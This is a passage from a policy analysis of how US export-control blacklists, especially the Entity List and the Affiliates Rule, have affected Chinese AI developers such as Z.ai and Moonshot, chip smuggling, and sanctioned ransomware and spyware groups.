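Tencent's success with the H20, a legal chip, was good evidence that the 2022 and 2023 thresholds were too loose. The H20 does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the H100's speed, but it has more memory, which matters a great deal for large models. It was also plentiful, and China bought almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Tencent's success shows little about what would happen if China could not buy such chips at all.

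The software argument is also weaker than it looks, because American developers can use the same techniques. If a method halves the computing power that a model needs, a lab with ten times as many chips can train a model twice as large and keep its advantage. Efficiency helps the lab with fewer chips catch up only if extra computing power stops mattering much beyond some level of ability. And if software could fully replace the better chips, Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay up to double for them. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reports that some China experts similarly argue that large-scale smuggling would be unnecessary if Beijing had comparable domestic chips.

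Current figures support part of the critics' case. If a third of China's computing power was smuggled in, the controls leaked badly. Even Epoch AI's lower estimate implies a share of about a fifth, and its upper estimate implies more than half. Chinese developers can also add capacity abroad without smuggling. ByteDance planned to do this with some 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

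But the smuggled chips provide only about 3 percent of global computing power by Epoch AI's median estimate, roughly what the American developer xAI had by itself at the end of 2025. Including the chips it bought legally or made at home, China has about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, between 8 and 9 percent of the world's total. Chinese developers have to share that among themselves and with every other Chinese user.

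Given its wealth and technical workforce, China would very likely have bought many more American chips in an open market, so the controls have probably constrained it substantially despite the smuggling. How many more is uncertain, particularly now that Beijing itself discourages buying them. The constraint comes mainly from the country-wide rules rather than the Entity List.

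## Keeping the list current and getting others to enforce it

BIS took more than five years to list Nettrix, which former Sugon staff had founded. A list that names companies one at a time therefore has to keep growing just to cover the same share of the trade. It also relies on people outside BIS to refuse the companies it names. Exporters matter most, but data-centre landlords, banks and foreign police matter too.

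### More than a year without a new name

BIS added names about every 35 days between 2018 and 2024, but the pace slowed before the additions stopped. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, counts 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October. The September round added 23 Chinese companies and a handful in Turkey, India, Singapore and elsewhere, partly for passing goods to Russia's military, according to Kharon. The October round, which took effect on October 8, covered 26 companies and three addresses, as BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) records. Listing an address is one way to catch a front company that changes its name but stays at the same office.

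Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. Koren and Spicher report that the Commerce Department then paused export control actions affecting China. In practice the pause extended beyond China. BIS added nobody from any country to the list in the first half of 2026, so it also stopped naming suppliers to Russia and Iran.

The next known additions are Megaspeed and six other companies, which BIS filed on 23 November 2026 and published two days later. A small round between July and November is possible, since BIS's *News and Updates* page doesn't reliably announce additions and omitted both the September and October 2025 rounds. If there was none, the gap lasted 413 days, long enough for eleven rounds at the old pace.

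Suppose 100 companies buy for listed parties and 50 of them are on the list themselves. Each month, one in twenty of the listed companies hands its business to a new, unlisted company, and BIS finds and lists one in twenty of the unlisted ones. These changes cancel out, so the list keeps covering 50 of the 100. If BIS stops adding names, the number falls to about 26 after thirteen months. These figures are invented, but at that rate BIS would take about twenty months on average to find a company, which is close to the 19 to 24 months between its amendments to Tenco's entry.

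The erosion is much slower for a company like Huawei, because a shell company cannot take over its factories and engineers. A pause mostly helps brokers and small trading firms.

Exporters can make up for some of the missing names, because the restrictions on a listed party apply under any name the exporter has reason to recognise. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS concluded that Cadence had reason to know this was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the list. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025, and its penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

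Two cases that BIS settled during the pause show that even large companies with compliance departments can fail at this. Applied Materials moved assembly and testing of some machines to South Korea to keep a customer that BIS had listed. According to Miller & Chevalier, its compliance staff used a test from import law to decide that the machines now counted as Korean. The German manufacturer Bosch shipped about $72 million of sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates between September 2020 and September 2024 without the licences that the foreign direct product rule required. Bosch reported this itself and paid a $36 million penalty, half the value of the goods. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its goods, the legal maximum.

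Huawei kept receiving sensors from a well-known supplier for four years after the rule took effect. BIS is hiring more agents to find such cases. It received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

### Covering companies by who owns them

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on 29 September 2025, would have made some of this chasing unnecessary. For decades, BIS had applied the Entity List only to the parties it named. The rule automatically extends the same restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Ownership can be direct or indirect, the stakes of several listed parties are added together, and a company already covered by the rule counts as a listed owner when the test is applied to companies it owns (BIS, 2025).

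Take two listed companies, A and D, with these holdings:

| Hypothetical company | Owners | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| B | A, 60%; private investors, 40% | Yes |
| C | B, 30%; D, 20%; private investors, 50% | Yes |
| E | A, 49%; private investors, 51% | No, but an exporter must make extra checks |
| F | A's former managers, 100% | No |

The rule treats B as restricted, so B's whole 30 percent stake in C counts, and D's 20 percent brings the total to exactly 50 percent. A's indirect interest in C is only 18 percent (60 percent of B's 30 percent), so counting that instead of B's full stake would give a total of 38 percent.

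Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the Affiliates Rule covered about 20,000 more companies in China alone, roughly 18 for every Chinese party on the list in January 2026. Inspur's unlisted subsidiaries could keep buying for two years after BIS listed the parent, but the rule would have immediately restricted those that Inspur owned by half or more. BIS would no longer have had to find each subsidiary, collect evidence about it and persuade a committee.

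The weakness is that a majority shareholding is easy to avoid. A could sell 11 percent of B to a friendly investor and keep running it with 49 percent. Nettrix and Aivres would both have fallen below the threshold, and Sophgo and the smuggling brokers had no known owner on the list at all. A significant minority stake requires an exporter to look harder, but share registers don't show ties through former colleagues who keep their old customers.

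The rule would also add little to controls on the most advanced AI chips, which country-wide rules already cover. It would mainly affect ordinary servers, components, software and chipmaking equipment, and the weaker AI chips for which BIS now considers licences.

Exporters would bear most of the burden. They would have to trace the owners of foreign customers through several layers, often in countries with poor records, and a change in a customer's ownership could make a previously lawful sale unlawful. Traders already have tools for this because the Treasury's sanctions have long used the same 50 percent test. BIS also eased the transition with a temporary licence for many dealings in allied countries and with joint ventures headquartered there.

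Automatic coverage would also restrict most of the 20,000 companies without any finding about their own conduct, whereas BIS normally has to point to specific facts about a party before listing it. Some of those companies presumably make harmless products for harmless customers, and their American suppliers would lose the business anyway. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers already drop unlisted Chinese customers out of caution, and automatic coverage would lead them to drop more.

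Even so, the case for the rule is fairly strong if the aim is to stop subsidiaries from buying for listed parents, which is the easiest kind of evasion because the replacement company already exists. The case is weak for stopping smuggling, since none of the large smuggling cases is known to have depended on a subsidiary at least half owned by a listed party.

### Retaliation and the truce

The rule was in force for six weeks. China responded with sweeping new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many electronic parts. On 30 October 2025 the two governments announced a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its rare-earth controls for the same period, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a note by Egan, Fisch and colleagues at the law firm Skadden.

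BIS suspended the rule for every country, so the subsidiaries of listed Russian and Iranian companies benefited from a deal with China. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but days beforehand BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. On 9 November, China's commerce ministry announced that it would keep some of its own measures suspended for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Those measures had barred 11 American companies from trading with China or making new investments there. The Affiliates Rule will return automatically in January unless BIS acts again.

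By the time the pause ends, listed companies will have had fourteen months to rearrange their shareholdings. Skadden advised its clients to use the pause to find out who owns their customers, but a Chinese parent company could also use it to cut its stakes below half. If the rule returns, it will probably cover fewer than the estimated 20,000 companies.

The truce did not cover every list. In June 2026 the Pentagon updated its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, which now has 188 entries, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, according to *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison 2026). China responded on 22 June by banning exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names drone makers, military contractors, and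 MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which the United States relies on to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. The order also forbids people in other countries to pass such goods on to the ten companies, much as US re-export rules do. On the same day China barred 46 American companies from its government procurement, according to *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

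The Section 1260H list has no direct effect on exports, yet it drew retaliation that cuts off real supplies. Beijing seems to respond to the public insult as well as to the economic damage, so it is a mistake to assume that a symbolic listing carries little risk. This also helps explain why the administration that allowed the Pentagon's update was holding back the Entity List additions, including DeepSeek, that Stan reported the same month.

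Both governments now use lists in negotiations. A company that expects the next summit to remove a restriction has less reason to change its business and more reason to stockpile and wait. But a restriction also gives a government leverage if the other side wants it lifted. China suspended its rare-earth controls in exchange for suspension of the Affiliates Rule, though it had introduced those controls partly in response to the rule, so it is hard to count this as a gain.

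### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought Nvidia chips, installed them in South-East Asian data centres and sold the computing power. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

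Megaspeed is suspected of renting computing power to Chinese companies from chips that stayed in Malaysia, which may have been lawful before the remote-access rule of November 2026. There is also a suspicion that chips were shipped on to China, which would have needed a licence. Epoch AI counts Megaspeed among the largest possible cases of diversion, but no prosecutor has announced charges against the company.

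According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

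Accounts of what happened next differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report based largely on unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a compilation of press reports, gives more detail. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators, saying that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had permitted the company to contact them about the case. The investigators declined a meeting, and when they forwarded the emails, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

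On this account, the lawyer's approach came before the pause but did not necessarily cause it. A request from criminal prosecutors is an ordinary reason for an agency to hold off, and the Commerce Department says it followed the rules.

BIS can list a company before any conviction, so the pause in the investigation does not explain why it took until November 2026 to list Megaspeed. Agencies sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the June 2025 inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen", and President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

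Publicity probably influenced the date of Megaspeed's listing more than new evidence did. The press began to examine the company closely in November, before BIS filed the listing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry. Bot Mutiny reports that Alibaba, whose subsidiary Apex is one of the seven listed companies, says it will use every legal avenue to protect its reputation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating and that he did not want companies to use the country to get around US controls.

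If the Affiliates Rule had not been suspended, listing Megaspeed International in Singapore would have automatically covered Speedmatrix and any majority-owned subsidiary that Megaspeed founded later. Apex would still have needed its own entry, because its parent Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list but not the Entity List. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, though it is an Indonesian company. The Malaysian trade ministry pointed out that the company neither runs nor rents a data centre in Malaysia.

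### What Malaysia added

Within a day of the filing, Malaysia said its investment agency would write to every data-centre operator in the country, advising them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

The advice matters because the Entity List does little about chips a company already has. An entry stops exporters from sending Speedmatrix new chips, spare parts or controlled software, but a Malaysian landlord who supplies a room, electricity and cooling for the chips already in Johor isn't exporting anything American. If landlords follow the advice, Speedmatrix also loses the use of those chips. It could try to sell them to an unlisted company in the same building, but the remote-access rule also requires a licence to transfer advanced chips within Malaysia unless the recipient's parent is American.

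However, the ministry has described the measure as advice, with legal action reserved for those who break the law, and Malaysian advice has no force in Indonesia or Thailand. No one has yet reported that a landlord switched off the Johor machines. The most direct sign of whether the listing worked would be whether those machines shut down, keep running, or restart under another company's name.

The early signs come from investors. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, quotes a property consultant in Johor who says that investors have not left but have become more selective, and that projects depending heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought that up to half of the capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might never be built. That is one man's guess, and he attributed the possible shortfall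 to the new rules. The listing came four days after the remote-access rule took effect, so nobody can yet separate their effects, and the rule is much broader.

Malaysia had good reasons to move quickly. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Americans were the largest foreign source of that investment, with about 60 billion ringgit compared with 38 billion from China. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule may face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The United States also rewards cooperation. In July it let the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies there receive advanced chips without a licence, citing the country's commitment to prevent diversion.

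However, cooperation has to run in both directions. Singapore asked the United States for help with its Megaspeed investigation in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". If so, the United States was slow to help enforce its own controls in Singapore. Singapore's police had already joined the inspection in June, and Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, although the company was not on the Entity List. Most of the pressure on Megaspeed in 2025 therefore came from Nvidia and Singapore's police, and little of it can be credited to the Entity List.

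### Whether lists work where governments and banks cooperate

The best evidence on how blacklists depend on cooperating governments comes from terrorism. The US State Department's list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations makes it a crime to give a listed group material support and requires American banks to freeze its funds. *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation, International Cooperation, and Terrorism* (Phillips 2019) studied groups around the world and found that listed groups went on to carry out fewer attacks, but only if they operated in countries aligned with the United States.

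Lists that depend on local enforcement would produce this pattern. In a friendly country, police will arrest a listed group's fundraisers and banks will close its accounts, while a group in a hostile country can ignore the American list. But aligned countries also tend to receive American intelligence, training and money, which could have reduced the attacks without any list.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's results support this, since UN sanctions constrained terrorist groups far more often than they constrained Iran or North Korea. Almost every government wants to stop al-Qaida, whereas the sanctions on Iran and North Korea targeted governments themselves. Chinese AI developers fall somewhere between the two. Beijing will not help enforce an American list, but the chips have to pass through countries that might.

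Governments can also use threats to make banks help enforce a blacklist. Secondary sanctions punish a foreign company for dealing with a target even when the deal has no American connection. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut foreign banks off from the US financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry.

Suppose a bank with a large international business earns $2 million a year from Russian payments and $200 million from business that needs access to dollars. It should drop the Russian customers as soon as it thinks the chance of punishment exceeds 1 percent a year. The threat can work without the Treasury punishing anyone, and a bank that is unsure which payments are military will probably refuse innocent ones too.

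Trade fell soon after the order. Turkey's exports to Russia dropped by about a third in the first quarter of 2024, and China's exports to Russia in March were about 16 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures. The Chinese comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat because March 2023 was an unusually strong month. China's exports to Russia later recovered, and over the whole of 2024 they were about 4 percent higher than in 2023.

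The bank example also explains the recovery. The threat does not deter a small regional bank with no dollar business, so traders moved their payments to such banks and to specialist agents. These routes probably cost more and took longer, which would still be a constraint. Total exports don't show this added cost and delay, or whether the military goods the order targeted fell by more than other goods.

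Banks play a smaller part in chip controls because an Entity List entry leaves most payments legal. They have much less reason to refuse a customer on that list than one the Treasury has put on the SDN List. Moving a chip buyer to the SDN List would give banks a stronger reason to refuse it, but it would also provoke Beijing more than an Entity List entry does.

The data-centre operator is more like the large bank. It needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, and often American customers, so losing access would cost it far more than one Chinese tenant is worth. A trading company set up for a single purchase is like the small regional bank, because its owners can abandon it afterwards. The threat of listing should therefore influence large landlords and cloud companies more than brokers, but only while they believe that BIS will act on it. The thirteen months in which BIS added no names gave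 them some reason to doubt that.

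## Comparing listed and unlisted Chinese AI developers

Zhipu, a Beijing company that now calls itself Z.ai, is the closest thing to a direct test of how an Entity List entry affects a leading AI developer. Tsinghua University incubated it in 2019, and it publishes the weights of its GLM language models. On 16 January 2025, BIS listed Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries, alleging that their AI research was helping modernise China's military.

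Three of its main Chinese rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, have stayed off the list. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, noted in mid-October that BIS had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Bot Mutiny names all seven companies that BIS added in November, and none of the three is among them. DeepSeek came closest, since the interagency panel had approved its listing by June.

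### What Z.ai said the listing cost it

Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it had to tell prospective buyers how much its blacklisting had hurt it. It said the effect had not been material. It also said that it had not relied on any item subject to the EAR between 2022 and June 2025, and that it expected no serious harm in the near future unless the United States widened its rules.

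A company about to sell shares has reason to play down a sanction, though it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. "Material" is also a loose standard. Z.ai lost 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) in the first half of 2025, so a modest rise in its costs might not have counted as material.

The statement is less surprising given that Z.ai was renting much of its computing power. Its research spending rose 86 percent in the first half of 2025, to 1.6 billion yuan, partly because it bought far more computing from other companies. The listing did not cover rented processors, so Z.ai could have trained models on rented American chips and still truthfully said that it relied on no controlled items.

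The listing also took away less than it would have a few years earlier, because the country-wide rules already covered Nvidia's best chips. Unlisted companies could still buy the H20 freely until April 2025. So Z.ai lost about three months of unrestricted H20 purchases, and after that had a lower chance of getting a licence than if it had not been listed.

Foreign customers do not seem to have left either. Z.ai's sales in Malaysia and Singapore of models installed on customers' own computers rose from 1.1 million yuan in all of 2024 to 17.9 million in the first half of 2025. Its total revenue for that half-year was more than four times that of a year earlier, although the earlier half had been weak and growth slowed to more than 60 percent in the third quarter. Because customers could still legally buy from Z.ai, the listing was unlikely to reduce its revenue much.

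### Did its models fall behind?

GLM-4.5, which Z.ai released six months after the listing, had 355 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. GLM-5 followed in February 2026 with 744 billion, according to Particle News. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5 beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro on some coding tasks but trailed Anthropic's Claude. The two releases were a little under seven months apart, while Moonshot, which was not listed, usually takes about six months between major models.

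By June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) was describing GLM-5.2 as a match for Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks done with little supervision. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was released in July and came close to the top American systems in ability, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026). In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for a time because the model was so skilled at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

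On public evidence, the blacklisted developer kept pace with its unlisted rivals for at least nineteen months. This does not show that either kept pace with American developers, and public test scores probably overstate the Chinese companies' abilities. When US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 hacking tasks, it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 such break-ins.

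According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an essay on how Chinese labs keep up, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have much better models in house. This is another reason for caution when comparing released models, since the comparison sets Z.ai's newest work against American work that is already some months old.

According to the same essay, distillation probably doesn't explain GLM-5.3. Z.ai credited more computing power and a larger, more varied set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. A lab can't copy those tasks, or the software for running them at scale, just by collecting another model's answers.

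This way of working also suits a company short of chips, because it can improve a base model several times without training a new one. Z.ai released its latest model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026. It builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, about the size of GLM-5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

### Raising money while on the list

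Investing in Z.ai stayed legal, and the company had little trouble raising money. It raised more than 8.3 billion yuan privately before its Hong Kong share sale, which brought in about HK$4.35 billion. Conventus Law calls the sale the first public offering by any developer of large AI models. Eleven large investors committed in advance to buy about two-thirds of the offering. MiniMax went public the next day.

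Z.ai's offering price valued it at $6.7 billion (Caixin, 2025). By June its market value was $119 billion (Caproasia, *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI*, 2026), and it was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai (Caixin, *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion*, 2026). Share prices in a boom are weak evidence about a company's access to chips, but the money matters for the replacement share because a company with billions to spend can pay more for the remaining supply.

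US policy even helped raise Z.ai's share price. The shares rose by a third on the day the company launched GLM-5.2, and Chang noted in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that the launch coincided with a US order to suspend top American models overseas. Foreign users who lost access to those models had a reason to try a Chinese one they could download and keep.

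Moonshot, which has no such entry, has been slower to go public. In July it was reportedly preparing a Hong Kong offering. One of its difficulties comes from Beijing. Yang and Osawa report in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that Moonshot is considering giving up its partly overseas corporate structure after signals from China's securities regulator.

### SenseTime, seven years on

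SenseTime, known for face recognition before it turned to large language models, has been on the list far longer. BIS added it in October 2019 as one of 28 Chinese organisations it accused of taking part in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The entry names the Beijing operating company, so SenseTime's other subsidiaries could still buy American goods for themselves.

Employees told the Financial Times in 2023 that SenseTime had also used intermediaries to obtain banned American components. The company said it complied with the law. SenseTime opened a large computing centre in Shanghai in 2022 and, by its own count, was running about 27,000 graphics processors in 2023.

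SenseTime's revenue rose from 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, then fell to 3.4 billion in 2023 before starting to recover. The fall is hard to attribute to the company's 2019 Entity List entry because Chinese cities were cutting their spending on surveillance in those years, the pandemic was disrupting business, and country-wide chip controls began in October 2022. Its main Chinese rivals in face recognition can't serve as an unlisted comparison either, because BIS listed Megvii and Yitu on the same day as SenseTime and CloudWalk the following year.

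A different list did delay SenseTime's fundraising by weeks. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from buying its shares, days before they were due to start trading in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, relaunched it about a week later with Chinese state-backed funds among the main buyers, and raised about $740 million.

### A rule that ignores names

The obvious gap in Z.ai's listing was that the company could still rent computing capacity, and BIS had left this gap on purpose. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 greatly narrows that position. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent buyers from using data centres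 in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Because the rule applies according to where a company is headquartered, it treats Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax alike, and would treat a new company founded in Shenzhen by one of their former employees the same way. An owner can still evade the rule by using a Singaporean nominee, at least until the data centre discovers who the real owner is.

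KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as an aggregate for the whole site, so it seems to add Chinese customers together. A Malaysian operator that rents 500 H100s to Moonshot and 400 to Z.ai would then be over the limit, although neither customer is over it alone.

A limit of 750 processors is low for training. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million processor-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. The run took about two months on 2,048 H800s and would have taken about five months on 750. Z.ai's next model is more than four times as large as V3.

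A developer could rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. That would help it serve users and run experiments, but it couldn't use all of them for one large training run, because the processors have to exchange results constantly and the rule counts linked sites together.

Several details make the rule harder to evade than an Entity List entry. It covers a later change of use, so an operator who buys chips for a Japanese customer may need a licence before passing them on to a Chinese one. It still applies to an American chip inside a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value. Its licence requirement for advanced chips in Malaysia also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

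The rule is weaker against chips already in place. Operators that keep Chinese customers without a licence past the 90-day deadline, 17 February 2027, "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is to their next order of chips. An operator content with its current hardware may decide to keep its Chinese customers, at least for a year or two.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) refers to a report that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7 percent between the end of October and 24 November. The drop is consistent with a large group of customers leaving, but rental prices move for many reasons and four weeks is a short time.

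### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported that both companies were struggling to stay on schedule. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, that month. Two people familiar with the matter said it was late, and one of them said American companies' safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new computing rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

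Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would move Kimi K4 to about the middle of 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, adds from the same report that Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had also slowed Moonshot, and it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

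All of this comes from unnamed Reuters sources, and Z.ai and Moonshot had not commented when the report was published. People close to a late project may prefer to blame Washington, and people who dislike the new rule have a motive to exaggerate its effects. GLM-5.5 did miss its date, but the longer delays are insiders' forecasts of the effects of a rule that had been in force for a week and that gives existing suppliers until February to comply.

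If a rule about American chips abroad could hold up GLM-5.5, though, Z.ai was presumably still counting on such chips almost two years after BIS blacklisted it, so the listing had not cut off its access. KIberblick cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3 as well, so both the listed company and the unlisted one had come to rely on American chips abroad.

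### What the comparison can and cannot tell

Z.ai and Moonshot make the best pair, since both publish strong models and depend on selling them:

| | Z.ai | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Since January 2025 | No |
| Main 2026 models | GLM-5, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 | Kimi K3 |
| Stock market | Hong Kong since January 2026 | Reportedly preparing to go public |
| Sign of a chip shortage | Appealed publicly for processors, February 2026 | Paused new subscriptions, July 2026 |
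| Source of chips | Own data centre with Chinese chips; apparently some American chips abroad | Rents abroad |
| Next flagship | GLM-5.5, perhaps early 2027 or later | Kimi K4, perhaps mid-2027 |

Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, and Moonshot, which is not, seem to have had similar shortages of computing capacity. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reports that Z.ai asked Chinese and foreign processor suppliers for help after GLM-5 came out. Five months later, Moonshot turned away new subscribers to K3 because it could not serve them all. Someone looking only at Z.ai would probably have blamed the Entity List for its shortage.

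In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Z.ai and Moonshot had both moved towards publishing their models, and that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power after the 2022 chip controls. This evidence is based on timing, so it can't prove that the controls caused the shift. But it makes it risky to attribute Z.ai's efficiency or openness to its blacklisting.

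A sample this small could only reveal a large effect. If the listing had reduced Z.ai's computing power by a tenth and its next model had taken correspondingly longer to train, a six-month cycle would have lengthened by less than three weeks. Nobody outside the company could distinguish that from an ordinary delay. The comparison makes it unlikely that the listing crippled Z.ai, but a loss of that size is still entirely possible.

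The companies also differed before BIS listed Z.ai in January 2025. BIS chose Z.ai for its alleged military links, which may also bring it state support. If so, that support would partly explain its steady progress, and the same listing might hurt Moonshot more.

The listing may also have a longer-term effect in the other direction, by pushing Z.ai to prepare early. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, while Moonshot is only now planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. But Z.ai might have built the centre anyway, since Beijing has been discouraging purchases from Nvidia, and nobody has published enough about the decision to tell which is true.

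The remote-access rule will allow another comparison of the two companies in 2027, and this time the unlisted one is more exposed. If its Kimi K4 is delayed by six months and the listed company's GLM-5.5 by only two or three, where each company got its chips will have mattered more than whether BIS had listed it.

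## How ransomware gangs, spyware firms and a crypto mixer responded to sanctions

Z.ai and Moonshot have offices, shareholders or investors, and published products, so outsiders can try to judge whether a listing hurt them. Many of the people who copy or misuse AI models are harder to identify. They work in small groups, can change names quickly and deal mostly in software. Governments have sanctioned several similar targets, including two ransomware gangs, two spyware makers and Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency.

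Each of them came under other pressure at about the same time, which makes the effect of the listing hard to isolate:

| Target | Listing | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Evil Corp | SDN List, December 2019; UK sanctions, October 2024 | US indictments |
| NSO Group | Entity List, November 2021 | Lawsuits by WhatsApp and Apple |
| Tornado Cash | SDN List, August 2022; removed March 2025 | Arrest of a developer in the Netherlands |
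| Intellexa | Entity List, July 2023; SDN List, March 2024 | Researchers published details of its servers |
| LockBit's administrator | US, UK and Australian sanctions, May 2024 | Police had seized LockBit's servers in February |

### Evil Corp hid behind other names

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can sell the victim the key. Most gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it. Evil Corp, a Russian group known for the banking malware Dridex, was already moving into ransomware when the US Treasury sanctioned it in December 2019. After that, American companies risked a penalty for paying Evil Corp, as did any firm that helped them pay.

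Evil Corp responded to sanctions by disguising who was demanding the ransom. *To HADES and Back* (2022), an analysis by the US security firm Mandiant, describes WastedLocker, a ransomware program that researchers tied to Evil Corp in June 2020. After the Treasury issued an advisory on ransom payments that October, WastedLocker disappeared and several closely related programs followed in quick succession. SentinelOne, another security firm, concluded that the same developers had written WastedLocker, Hades, PhoenixLocker, PayloadBIN and Macaw.

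Investigators could still link these programs because their code and the methods used to break in were similar. Members of the group then began using LockBit, a ransomware brand that many unrelated criminals rented. Mandiant thought this would make them harder to identify and save them the work of rewriting their own software.

LockBit's customers, known as affiliates, kept 80 percent of each ransom and paid 20 percent to its operators. If victims paid LockBit as readily as they had paid Evil Corp, using LockBit as a disguise cost Evil Corp about a fifth of its income, minus whatever it saved on development. That would be a replacement share of roughly 80 percent, so the sanctions would have cost Evil Corp far less than losing all its American victims.

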